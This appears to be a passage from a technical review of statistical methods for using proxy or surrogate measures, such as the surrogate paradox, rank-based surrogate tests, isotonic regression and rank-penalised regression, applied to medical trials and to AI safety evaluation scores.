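According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see who responded. The drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

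After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common with the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

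Because the trial was randomised, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, the trial only included patients who had had heart attacks and had few or no symptoms of arrhythmia. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the finding to other heart conditions.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Let S be the proxy and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. The superscript is 1 for treated units and 0 for untreated units, and a stands for either.

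1. *Positive association.* Within each group, a better proxy value goes with a better outcome: P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s.
2. *Upward shift.* Treatment improves the proxy across its whole range: P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s.
3. *No residual harm.* At any given proxy value, treated units do at least as well as untreated ones: P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s.

The safety-training example meets the conditions of positive association and an upward shift, which guarantee that moving from a 50% to a 70% pass rate does no harm by itself. That step raises the share of safe runs from 0.60 to 0.68. "No residual harm" would guarantee that the remaining step, from untreated to treated runs with the same proxy result, does no harm either, but the example breaks this condition. Among runs that pass the proxy, the safe share is 0.6 with treatment and 0.8 without it, and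 among runs that fail, it is 0.2 with treatment and 0.4 without it.

The invented heart drug violates the same condition, even though it works only through the rhythm. Among patients whose rhythm stays uncorrected, 97% of the untreated do well, compared with only 10% of the treated. This is because the drug has corrected the rhythm of nearly everyone for whom it didn't matter, so the patients left uncorrected are mostly the vulnerable ones. Arguing that an intervention has no side effects is therefore not enough, because the units at a given proxy value must also be comparable with and without the intervention.

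An evaluator can check only the upward shift without target data. That check requires the full distribution of proxy scores, since an intervention can raise the average while lowering the worst scores. Checking for positive association requires target results from both groups. Checking for residual harm requires target results under the new intervention, and an evaluator who has those can compare the outcomes directly, without the proxy.

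*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) makes a similar point about medical trials. Researchers can test the conditions in an earlier study that measured the outcome, but applying the result to a new study assumes that the relationship between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. If the safety training had lowered the share of safe runs by 5 percentage points at each proxy result instead of 20, it would still have broken the third condition, but the overall share of safe runs would have risen from 60% to 63%.

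### Weaker guarantees

For yes-or-no outcomes, Yin and colleagues derive a criterion that needs outcome data only from untreated units. It assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy and that earlier research has established how much the proxy affects the outcome. That effect must exceed a threshold. In the safety-training example, if 70% of treated runs pass the check, the threshold is the share of treated runs that fail (0.3) plus the share of untreated runs with both a pass and a good outcome (0.4), which makes 0.7. This is the largest effect possible given the untreated figures, so no proxy could meet the criterion. If 90% of treated runs passed, the threshold would be 0.5, still above the 0.4 difference in the table.

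Hsiao and colleagues ask how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to change for the treatment to become harmful. They generate many alternative relationships close to the one in the old study, apply each to the surrogate values in the new study, and count how often the predicted effect on the outcome is negative. In the safety-training example, the higher pass rate adds 8 points to the predicted rate of safe runs, so the overall effect would be negative if the rate fell by more than 8 points at every proxy result. An evaluator who has seen past interventions cause drops of that size shouldn't rely on the proxy to show the direction of change.

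A single earlier study gives little basis for judging how far the relationship might plausibly change. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses several completed studies to estimate the probability of a paradox in the next one. Its simulations use ten studies of 100 participants each, which is more than most developers have for a costly safety evaluation.

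Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a more cautious method in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so trial data can't show whether the patients whose surrogate improves are the ones whose outcome improves. Liu and colleagues consider a wide range of possibilities and give the surrogate the weight that performs best in the worst case. If the data are consistent with the surrogate and outcome moving in opposite directions, the weight shrinks towards zero.

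One test compared a cautious method with a conventional one on kidney trials, using the change in kidney function at 18 months to predict the treatment effect at two years. The measured effect in the target trial was 1.66. With the weight learned from one of the other trials, the cautious method predicted 1.25 and the conventional method 1.46. With the weight learned from another trial, the cautious method predicted almost exactly zero and the conventional method 3.88, with a very large standard error. In that second case, the cautious method avoided a large overestimate, but it also made almost no use of a surrogate that was the same measurement taken six months earlier.

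All these methods deal with average effects except the one in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Liu and colleagues, 2017), which deals with effects on individuals. The paper shows that a treatment can improve an individual's surrogate but harm that individual, even when the averages show no paradox. In safety evaluation, a fix that helps on average may likewise make some kinds of task more dangerous while their proxy scores improve.

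### A test based on ranks

In 2024 the statisticians Layla Parast, Tianxi Cai and Lu Tian proposed a way to judge a surrogate from one small trial using only ranks. Hughes, Parast and colleagues (2025), in *RISE*, explain the test and extend it. It starts with the chance that a randomly chosen treated unit has a better outcome than a randomly chosen untreated one, with ties counting half:

U_Y = P(Y¹ > Y⁰) + ½P(Y¹ = Y⁰).

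A value of 0.5 means no effect, and higher values mean benefit. U_S is the same probability for the surrogate. The test accepts the surrogate if the difference, δ = U_Y − U_S, is reliably below a tolerance ε. Like the rank coefficients, U_Y and U_S depend only on order, so the outcome and the surrogate can be measured on different scales. The ranks here compare treated with untreated units, so they don't show whether the surrogate and the outcome put individual units in the same order.

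Researchers can set ε in advance or derive it from the size of the trial. The second method sets ε to U_Y minus the smallest U_S that the trial could detect with, say, 80% power, so a larger trial allows a larger gap between the two effects. With 25 units in each group and a 5% significance level, the smallest detectable U_S is about 0.71, so a U_Y of 0.80 gives an ε of 0.09. With 250 in each group, the smallest detectable U_S is about 0.56, and ε rises to 0.24.

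The original test is also one-sided, so it can miss the paradox. In the safety-training example, U_S is 0.60 and U_Y is 0.44, so δ is −0.16. That is below any tolerance, so a large enough trial would accept the proxy even though the training did harm. Parast and colleagues assume the three conditions separately, and the test doesn't check them. In *RISE*, Hughes and colleagues use a two-sided version that requires δ to lie between −ε and ε. It would reject this proxy with ε at 0.1 but not at 0.2.

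*RISE* also extends the test to thousands of candidate markers. It tests each one, corrects for the number of tests, combines those that pass into a weighted score, and tests that score on data not used in the screening. Hughes and colleagues (2026) add a meta-analysis that pools each marker's δ over several trials. They applied it to four studies of flu vaccination with 334 participants, looking for early changes in gene activity that could stand in for the antibody response four weeks later. Seven of 258 groups of genes passed the screening, and their combined score had a δ close to zero in all four studies.

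### Equal effects without a relationship

The two statistics can match even if the proxy and the outcome are independent within each group. Suppose this is true and a treatment raises both the share of good proxy results and the share of good outcomes from 0.5 to 0.7. Both statistics are then 0.6 and δ is zero, as they would be with a perfect proxy, but treated units have a 70% chance of a good outcome whether their proxy result is good or bad.

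One check in the 2026 paper shows this with real data. Hughes and colleagues shuffled the antibody results among the participants in each study, which removed any link between a person's gene activity and antibodies. They counted every marker that passed as a false positive. But U_Y depends only on the antibody results and U_S only on the gene activity, so shuffling the antibody results doesn't change either statistic, or δ, which is calculated from them. It changes only the estimated standard error, so a marker whose effect truly matched the antibody effect before the shuffle still matches it afterwards.

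In *RISE*, Hughes and colleagues say that the test looks for trial-level surrogates and may miss individual-level ones. That is a fair defence, since neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. But one trial provides only one pair of effects, and the two can match by coincidence. If safety training shortens a model's replies about as reliably as it reduces unsafe actions, reply length passes the test. Pooling several trials makes coincidence less likely, but the four flu studies all involved the same type of vaccine, so they can't show whether the match would hold for another type.

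### The Bayesian critique

The test can also reject a good surrogate. *A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation* (Carlotti and Parast, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups of patients, such as smokers and non-smokers. Treatment raises both the outcome and the surrogate by 5 points in everyone. The outcome starts at 0 in both groups, but the surrogate starts at 0 in one and −10 in the other. Treated patients nearly always have better outcomes than untreated ones, so U_Y is close to 1. But a quarter of comparisons pair a treated patient from the low group with an untreated patient from the high group, and in these the treated patient has the lower surrogate value (−5 against 0). U_S is therefore about 0.75 and δ about 0.25, although the surrogate tracks the treatment effect almost perfectly.

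Carlotti and Parast prefer to compare each unit with itself. They define V_Y as the probability that a unit does better with treatment than without it, define V_S in the same way for the surrogate, and use the difference, θ = V_Y − V_S. In the example θ is about zero, as it should be. But a patient in an ordinary trial is either treated or untreated, so the data never fully determine θ. Carlotti and Parast fill in the missing results with a Bayesian model, and its prior assumptions still affect the answer however large the trial is.

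For each setting, they compared the two methods in 500 simulated trials of 50 patients. The table gives the share of trials in which each method accepted the surrogate.

| Simulated surrogate | Rank test | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Near copy of the outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Good surrogate, non-normal data | 0.56 | 0.06 |
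| Good surrogate, two groups with different starting levels | 0.075 | 1.00 |

Carlotti and Parast designed the last setting to break the rank test, and the Bayesian method had the advantage of using data on each patient's group. It follows from their algebra that comparing treated and untreated patients only within the same group also brings δ back to zero, which is simpler and needs no Bayesian model. The Bayesian method assumes normal data, and in the fourth setting, where that assumption is wrong, it misses most good surrogates.

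There seems to be no separate reply to the critique. Parast helped write the original test, the critique, and the 2026 meta-analysis paper, which came two months after the critique. The 2026 paper still uses the rank statistics, on the grounds that they need few assumptions and work across different scales.

The disagreement matters less when researchers can measure the same unit under both conditions. *RISE* includes a version for paired data that compares each person's results before and after vaccination, which estimates the within-unit probabilities that Carlotti and Parast prefer. An AI developer can do the same by running the old and new versions of a model on the same tasks, so hard tasks are never compared with easy ones. Pairing doesn't remove the problem of coincidental matches, because shuffling the outcomes among tasks would still leave θ unchanged.

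## When does imposing the proxy's order make noisy safety scores more accurate?

The strictest way to sharpen noisy target results with a proxy is an order constraint, which requires the estimated target values to follow the proxy's order exactly. **Isotonic regression** finds the estimates that obey the constraint and are closest to the observed results. If y₁, …, yₙ are the observed rates, listed from the model the proxy ranks safest to the one it ranks least safe, the estimates x₁, …, xₙ minimise

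Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² subject to x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ,

where the weight wᵢ is the number of episodes for model i. The proxy's scores do not appear in the formula, only the order they give.

### Pooling neighbours

The usual way to find the estimates is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Several statisticians worked out the theory independently in the 1950s, according to de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009), in *Isotone Optimization in R*. With the better proxy and the five imaginary models from earlier, it goes like this:

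1. List the observed rates in the proxy's order. For models A to E they are 0.10, 0.25, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30.
2. Find neighbours in the wrong order. B (0.25) is above C (0.15), and D (0.40) is above E (0.30).
3. Replace each such pair with its average. B and C both become 0.20, and D and E both become 0.35.
4. Compare again, treating each pooled block as one unit, and keep pooling until nothing is out of order. Here 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 are in order, so the algorithm stops.

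The total squared error over the five models falls from 0.0262 to 0.0042.

When the numbers of episodes differ, the algorithm averages the failure rates, weighting each by its number of episodes. If B had failed 20 episodes out of 80 and C 3 out of 20, their pooled rate would be 23 out of 100, or 0.23. These pooled rates are also the maximum-likelihood estimates for pass-or-fail data under an order constraint, a problem that Brunk solved in 1955.

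Pooling never changes the overall average, which is 0.24 both before and after, so the order constraint can't correct a target evaluation that overstates every model's rate.

### Why a correct order cannot hurt

The five rates form a single point in five-dimensional space. Let y be the observed point, θ the true one and x̂ the isotonic estimate. The points whose coordinates follow the proxy's order form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. By definition, x̂ is the point in this set nearest to y, called the projection of y onto the set.

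If the proxy's order is correct, θ is in the set too, and so is every point on the line from x̂ to θ. Moving a fraction t of the way along this line can't bring us closer to y, so

‖y − x̂ − t(θ − x̂)‖² ≥ ‖y − x̂‖² for every t between 0 and 1.

Expanding the left side, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives (y − x̂)·(θ − x̂) ≤ 0. In other words, the angle at x̂ between the directions to y and to θ is at least a right angle. It follows that

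‖y − θ‖² ≥ ‖y − x̂‖² + ‖x̂ − θ‖².

So the raw error is at least as large as the squared adjustment plus the remaining error. In the example, four estimates moved by 0.05 each, so the squared adjustment is 0.0100. The raw error of 0.0262 is more than the sum of this adjustment and the remaining error of 0.0042. With unequal weights, the same proof works for weighted distances.

The inequality also shows that the error falls by at least the squared adjustment, which depends only on the data. An evaluator who is sure of the order therefore knows that the error has fallen by at least 0.0100, even without knowing the true rates.

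Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, states the result as an average over repetitions, but the proof applies to every dataset and needs no assumption about the noise. It covers only the total error, so individual estimates can still get worse. If B had scored 0.15 and C 0.05, pooling them at 0.10 would reduce C's error from 0.17 to 0.12 but increase B's from 0.01 to 0.06.

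If the noise is normal and independent and the proxy's order is complete and correct, imposing that order gives each model's estimate a lower mean squared error than its raw result. Lee (1981) proved this in *The Quadratic Loss of Isotonic Regression Under Normality*. Kelly (1989), in *Stochastic Reduction of Loss in Estimating Normal Means by Isotonic Regression*, proved the stronger result that errors above any given size become less likely for each estimate. Failure rates from twenty episodes are only roughly normal, so these results hold approximately here.

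### How much a correct order helps

The gain is largest when the true values are close together compared with the noise. Let each of n observed results have noise variance σ², so that the raw total error averages nσ². If all the true values are equal and the noise is normal, the isotonic total averages only

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For five models this is 2.28σ² instead of 5σ², a reduction of 54%. For a hundred models it is 5.19σ² instead of 100σ². At the other extreme, as Su notes, when the true values are very far apart, the observed results are almost always in the right order already, so there is nothing to pool and no gain.

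Between these extremes, Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, give an upper bound on the average error per model,

C(σ²V/n)^(2/3) + Cσ² log(en)/n,

where V is the gap between the highest and lowest true values and C is a constant. If an evaluator tests eight times as many models over the same range, the first term falls to a quarter, while the raw error per model stays at σ². More models in the same range means smaller gaps between neighbours, so each estimate can draw on more of them. The bound describes how error falls in large panels. It says little about five models, because C is unspecified.

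The 84% reduction in the example was lucky. The gaps between neighbouring true rates are 0.06 to 0.10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.11. Even if all five true rates had been equal, the average reduction would have been only about 54%.

### Following the worse proxy

The worse proxy ranks the models A, C, D, E, B, so the observed rates in its order are 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The algorithm pools D and E at 0.35. That is above B's 0.25, so B joins the block and all three get their average, 0.317.

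| Model | True rate | Observed rate | Better order imposed | Worse order imposed | Worse order, unlimited episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.317 | 0.287 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.287 |
| E | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.287 |
| Total squared error | | 0.0262 | 0.0042 | 0.0339 | 0.0259 |

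The error has risen (negative transfer), even though both rank coefficients between this proxy and the truth are +0.4. The proof does not apply here because the true rates do not follow the proxy's order. B accounts for nearly three quarters of the new error. D's estimate happens to improve, from 0.40 to almost exactly its true value.

More target data would not solve the problem. As the number of episodes grows, the raw error goes to zero, but the constrained estimates converge to the values closest to the truth among those that follow the proxy's order (Fang and Guntuboyina, 2017, *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification*). For the worse proxy, those values have an error of 0.0259, the smallest possible for any estimates in that order. The raw total error averages 0.833/n with n episodes per model. With 33 or more episodes, this is below 0.0259,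 so ignoring the proxy would give more accurate estimates on average.

The constrained results may also look deceptively stable. Fang and Guntuboyina consider six true values that fall from 5 to −5 while the constraint requires them to rise. When the noise is small, the estimates are all nearly equal and close to zero. Noise adds only σ² to their total error, compared with 6σ² for the raw results, so an evaluator who repeated the test would get almost the same wrong answer each time.

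### Which mistakes in the order matter

A positive correlation is therefore not enough to justify imposing the proxy's order, because it depends only on ranks, and the harm from a wrong order also depends on the noise and the distances between true values. If every gap between the five true rates were half as large, the worse proxy's correlation would still be 0.4, but its minimum error would fall by three quarters, to 0.0065. The evaluator could then run up to 135 episodes per model before the raw results were certain to be better on average.

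A very high correlation doesn't guarantee more accurate scores either. Suppose 99 models have true rates spread evenly from 2% to 8%, and one has a rate of 90%. If a proxy ranks the 99 perfectly but ranks the dangerous model as the safest of all, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.94. Even with unlimited target data, imposing the proxy's order would lower the dangerous model's estimated rate to about 5%.

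We can calculate the constraint's effect exactly for two models whose scores have normally distributed noise. The effect depends on the gap between the models' true values, measured here in standard deviations of the noise in the observed difference. The table assumes both results are equally noisy.

| True gap | Change in total error, correct order | Change in total error, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
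| 0 | −25% | −25% |
| 0.5 | −20% | −17% |
| 1 | −12% | +12% |
| 2 | −2% | +152% |

Imposing even the wrong order reduces error if the gap is below about 0.84, because averaging two noisy results for similar models removes more error than it adds. With twenty episodes each, the gap between B and C is about 0.5, so reversing that pair would not increase error on average. That gap would reach 0.84 at about 60 episodes each. The worse proxy also reverses B and E, whose gap at twenty episodes is already 1.6, above that threshold.

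The asymmetry in the last row matters most in practice. For pairs that are far apart, imposing the correct order improves accuracy very little, since the order is usually clear from the data anyway, but imposing the wrong order reduces accuracy a lot.

A large peer-review experiment shows how a weak ranking can be useful when scores are noisy. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors who had submitted several papers to a machine-learning conference to rank their own papers. The 1,342 rankings they received only weakly predicted review scores. On a ten-point scale, authors' top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. For 42% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as well as the top-ranked one.

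The researchers picked one review of each paper at random, imposed the authors' order on these scores, and compared the results with the average of each paper's other reviews. The mean squared error fell by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. The error against the true expected score probably fell by a larger percentage, because noise in the other reviews adds to the measured error both before and after the change.

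Some of this gain probably comes from pooling noisy scores rather than from what authors know about their papers. Single reviews are very noisy, and the first row of the table shows that pooling papers of equal quality helps whatever order is imposed. A comparison with random rankings would show how much the authors' ranking itself contributes.

Safety evaluators could test whether a proxy helps by imposing its order on the rates from half of each model's episodes, then checking whether the resulting estimates predict the other half better than the raw rates do. Noise in the second half adds the same amount to both errors on average, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the gain. However, using only half the episodes makes the rates noisier, which favours imposing the order. A proxy that improves estimates from ten episodes may worsen estimates from twenty. A panel of five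 models is also too small for a reliable answer.

If an evaluator isn't confident about the widely separated pairs, a rank penalty is safer because it pulls estimates towards the proxy's order without forcing them to follow it.

### Ties and partial orders

Proxies often give several models the same score, for instance when those models all refuse every prompt. De Leeuw and colleagues describe three ways to handle such ties. These would apply, for example, if the better proxy had tied C and D.

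- The **primary** approach imposes no order between C and D, but both must be at least as high as B and no higher than E. The estimates are the same as before, with a total error of 0.0042.
- The **secondary** approach forces C and D to be equal, at 0.275. The error is 0.0200.
- The **tertiary** approach only requires the average of C and D to lie between B and E. It already does, so nothing changes and the error stays at 0.0262.

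The primary approach is the most common in practice and usually the sensible choice here. The secondary approach assumes that models tied on the proxy are also tied on the target, so the guarantee for a correct order doesn't apply to it when those models differ on the target.

An evaluator can also impose only the comparisons that seem trustworthy, which gives a partial order. *Estimation and inference of domain means subject to shape constraints* (Oliva, Meyer and Opsomer, 2018) gives the example of salaries, which one might expect to be higher in big cities than in small ones without knowing how the big cities rank against each other. In the paper's simulations, such constraints improved survey estimates, especially for groups with little data.

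Suppose model B came from a different developer than the other models, and the evaluator trusted the worse proxy only within a developer. B would keep its observed rate of 0.25, the others would follow the order A, C, D, E, and the total error would be 0.0152, well below the raw rates' error of 0.0262. If the evaluator instead used a more mechanical rule, ignoring the proxy only for models next to each other in its ranking, D and B would still be pooled and the error would rise to 0.0390. This rule does badly because it drops only comparisons between neighbors, while the worse proxy ranks B three places too low.

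With a partial order, the total error still can't rise if the comparisons are correct, but the estimate for a single model may become less accurate, even on average. *Quadratic Loss of Order Restricted Estimators for Treatment Means with a Control* (Lee, 1988) studies a control group whose mean is known to be no higher than that of any treatment group, when the order among the treatments is unknown. If each observation has equal weight and there are enough treatments, imposing the order makes the control's estimate less accurate than its raw average.

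The lowest of many noisy results is likely to be far too low. Suppose a baseline model is known to be at least as safe as fifty others, all with a true failure rate of 0.20, and each model runs twenty episodes. The baseline scores exactly 0.20, but by luck one of the fifty has no failures, three have one each, and the rest have at least two. The constraint pools the baseline with those four models, which lowers its estimate to 0.07. An evaluator who cares most about the baseline should not use this constraint.

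Using several proxies also gives a partial order if the evaluator orders two models only when all the proxies agree. With more proxies, however, the error falls more slowly as models are added. Han, Wang and colleagues show in *Isotonic Regression in General Dimensions* that, for n models spread over a regular grid of proxy scores, the worst-case error per model shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) with two proxies and n^(−1/3) with three, compared with n^(−2/3) with one. Eight times as many models would cut this error to about a quarter with one proxy, but only to about half with three.

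### Confidence intervals after pooling

D and E together failed 14 of 40 episodes, a rate of 0.35. Treating those episodes as one sample gives a conventional 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.50. This interval assumes that the two models have the same true failure rate, but the constraint only requires that E's is no lower than D's. It also doesn't account for the fact that the data determined which models to pool.

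If the order is wrong, such an interval can be badly misleading. With 1,000 episodes per model, the worse proxy's block of D, E and B would typically have an interval of 0.27 to 0.30. The true rates are 0.32, 0.38 and 0.16, so the interval would miss all three.

Park, Kalbfleisch and Taylor (2014) report in *Confidence Intervals Under Order Restrictions* that, even when the order is right, standard confidence intervals based on large-sample theory, likelihood ratios or the bootstrap (resampling the data) perform poorly if some true means are close together. Pooling helps most in these same cases.

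One cautious option is to centre the raw interval on the isotonic estimate without changing its width. If D's noise has a known standard deviation of 0.10, its raw interval of 0.20 to 0.60 becomes 0.15 to 0.55. Under Kelly's conditions, large errors are less likely after pooling, so the moved interval contains the true value at least as often as the raw one. *Confidence Interval Estimation Subject to Order Restrictions* (Hwang and Peddada, 1994) proves related results for several partial orders. However, the interval is no narrower, so it doesn't show the gain in precision.

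*Confidence intervals for multiple isotonic regression and other monotone models* (2020) gives a method for getting narrower intervals in large panels. Each interval's width depends on how much data is in the pooled block, and the critical value is adjusted for how the block was selected from the data. This method, too, assumes that the order is correct, so an evaluator who doubts the proxy should report the raw rates and their intervals alongside the pooled ones.

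## How can an imperfect ranking be used without being fully trusted?

A rank penalty, unlike an order constraint, pulls the estimates towards the proxy's order with a strength that the analyst sets or learns from the target data. A roughly correct ranking can then inform the estimates without overriding good evidence.

### A penalty for disagreeing with the ranking

*Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* (Henderson, 2026) develops such a method, called RASPER (rank-associated penalised regression), for medical risk models. It is meant for a small study that could benefit from an established risk model built on many more patients. In one example, the small study measures the response of PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer, while the established models predict how long patients live before the cancer progresses. Scores for one outcome are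 on the wrong scale for the other, but Henderson argues that the *order* of patients by risk often still carries over. The paper assumes this and doesn't test it across real risk models.

Suppose the small study has n patients. Patient i has characteristics xᵢ and outcome Yᵢ, and the established model gives the patient rank rᵢ. The method works like this:

1. The new model predicts outcomes from a weighted sum of characteristics, xᵢ·β. Any choice of weights β implies a ranking, in which patient i's rank is the number of patients j with xᵢ·β ≥ xⱼ·β.
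2. These ranks jump whenever two patients swap places, which makes the best weights hard to find. Henderson therefore replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve, g(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u/ν)). The smoothed rank is ψᵢ = Σⱼ g((xᵢ − xⱼ)·β), and a smaller ν brings it closer to the true rank.
3. The agreement between the two rankings is D = Σᵢ rᵢψᵢ / 4n². Without ties, Spearman's coefficient depends on the new model's ranks only through this sum, so D is a smooth substitute for it.
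4. The chosen weights minimise

target loss + (α/2)Σβₖ² − λ log D.

The target loss measures how badly the new model fits the small study's own data, for instance by squared error. The second term comes from ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all the weights towards zero to reduce noise. With λ = 0, RASPER is ordinary ridge regression and ignores the established model.

Apart from a constant, the sum in D can be rearranged as a sum over the pairs of patients that both models put in the same order, with each pair weighted by the gap between its ranks. A pair ranked first and tenth counts nine times as much as a pair of neighbours. Going from a completely reversed order to perfect agreement changes log D by less than 0.7, so disagreement can never add more than 0.7λ to the penalty. With λ fixed, enough target data will always outweigh a wrong ranking, which is not true of an order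 constraint.

Henderson gives a second version based on Kendall's coefficient, which weights all pairs equally. As printed, its D is negative when the two models disagree on more than half of the pairs. A negative number has no logarithm, so this version rules out such fits.

Because of the smoothing, D depends on how far apart the new model's predictions are, as well as on their order. A correctly ordered pair counts for 73% of its weight if the predictions differ by ν and 99% if they differ by 5ν, so the penalty slightly favours spreading the predictions out. Rescaling the established model's scores has no effect, because only their ranks enter the formula. Henderson sets ν to a tenth of the length of the unpenalised weight vector, intending g to reach 0.99 at a gap of a quarter of that length. The formula gives 0.92 at that gap, and ν would have to be about half as large for g to reach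 0.99.

Henderson recommends choosing λ and α by leave-one-out cross-validation. The analyst tries a grid of values, including zero for both. For each pair of values, the analyst fits the model without one patient, measures the loss on that patient, and repeats this for every patient. The analyst then selects the pair with the lowest average loss.

### What the ranking adds

Henderson's first simulation has five patient characteristics and 11 combinations of a true model and an established one, six of which are shown in the table. Errors are relative to least squares, which uses the small study's data without any penalty, so values below 1 are improvements. Distance is how far the established model's scores are from the true expected outcomes.

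| Rank correlation | Distance | RASPER (Spearman) | Ridge | Shrinkage to external weights | Angle-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.87 | 8.3 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.69 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.68 | 10.2 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| 0.28 | 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.07 | 15.9 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same rank correlation, but the scores are much further apart in the fourth. Shrinking towards the established model's weights beats ridge regression in the third row (0.82 against 0.93) but is worse than using no penalty in the fourth (1.03). RASPER beats ridge regression in both.

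The first row shows how much accuracy RASPER loses by discarding levels when the established model is exactly right. Shrinking towards that model's weights cuts the error to 0.11, while RASPER reaches only 0.63, or 0.45 in its Kendall version. When the rank correlation is low, RASPER's error is 0.01 or 0.02 higher than ridge regression's.

Ridge regression uses no outside information, so comparing RASPER with ridge is the fair way to measure what the ranking adds. At a correlation of 0.68, the error falls from 0.76 with ridge to 0.70 with RASPER, or about 8%. Most of the improvement over least squares comes from the ridge term.

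Henderson also tried a simpler way to use the ranking, adding each patient's rank as a characteristic in a least-squares fit. In all 11 settings, this was worse than ignoring the ranking, with relative errors from 1.24 to 1.40. The rank depends largely on characteristics already in the model, so it adds noise and little information.

The advantage of ranks is clearer in a second simulation, where the established model is a complicated nonlinear formula. Methods that borrow weights can't use such a formula directly, so Henderson gave them its closest linear approximation. RASPER uses only the formula's ranking of the patients. At a rank correlation of 0.65, RASPER's error was 0.67, compared with 0.85 for ridge regression and 0.77 for the best method that borrowed weights. RASPER had the lowest error, or tied for it, in all six settings with a correlation above 0.4. AI proxies resemble this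 case because a proxy evaluation normally provides scores but no formula that an evaluator could borrow.

### Seventy-nine patients with prostate cancer

Henderson's one real application concerns men with advanced prostate cancer who received an immune checkpoint inhibitor, a type of immunotherapy that few such patients get. Of the 24,490 cancer patients in a database, 3,211 had prostate cancer, 129 of those had received the treatment, and 79 of those met the study's other conditions. The established model was a four-item risk score for patients on a chemotherapy drug. The score gives relative death rates, while the new model predicts average survival time over three years, so the score's weights are on the wrong scale for the new model.

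One of the four items is poor general fitness, which is well known to shorten survival. Very few of the 79 patients were in poor condition, and least squares gave this item a weight of +24, which wrongly suggests longer survival. Ridge regression reduced the weight to +11. RASPER gave +1 in its Spearman version and −7 in its Kendall version.

This shows that the method runs on a small dataset and can correct an implausible estimate. It doesn't show that the predictions became more accurate, because Henderson reports the weights and the agreement between rankings but doesn't report prediction errors on patients left out of the fit. RASPER's ranking agreed more closely with the established model's, but the penalty rewards that agreement, so the closer match isn't evidence of accuracy.

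### Borrowing scores instead of ranks

The two rival methods in the table use more of the source than its ranking. Gu, Han and Duan (2022), in *Robust angle-based transfer learning in high dimensions*, compare them. If w is the source's weight vector, distance-based shrinkage minimises

target loss + λ‖β − w‖².

It works well if the source's weights are close to the right ones. Angle-based shrinkage assumes only that they point in a similar direction, and minimises

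target loss + λ‖β‖² − 2η w·β.

The last term rewards agreement in direction, and the analyst sets its strength, η, separately from λ. Setting η = 0 removes the source's influence, and η = λ gives distance-based shrinkage. If both are very large, the estimate is a rescaled copy of the source, (η/λ)w.

Distance-based shrinkage pulls the estimate towards w, whereas ridge regression pulls it towards zero. Roughly speaking, the source helps if w is closer than zero is to the true weights β, which means

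‖w − β‖² < ‖β‖², or equivalently 2w·β > ‖w‖².

*Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) proves an exact version of the condition for a simple case with uncorrelated inputs and more weights than observations. Noise in the source adds to the condition's right-hand side, making it harder to meet. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the target sample, so in this case more target data would not turn a harmful source into a helpful one.

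A positive association makes w·β positive, but the condition requires more than that. If the source's weights are typically twice as large as the target's, the condition fails at any correlation below 1. In simulations with this ratio, Gu and colleagues found that distance-based shrinkage did worse than ignoring the source at every correlation they tried, up to 0.95. The mismatch in scale caused negative transfer even when the source's weights were almost perfectly correlated with the target's.

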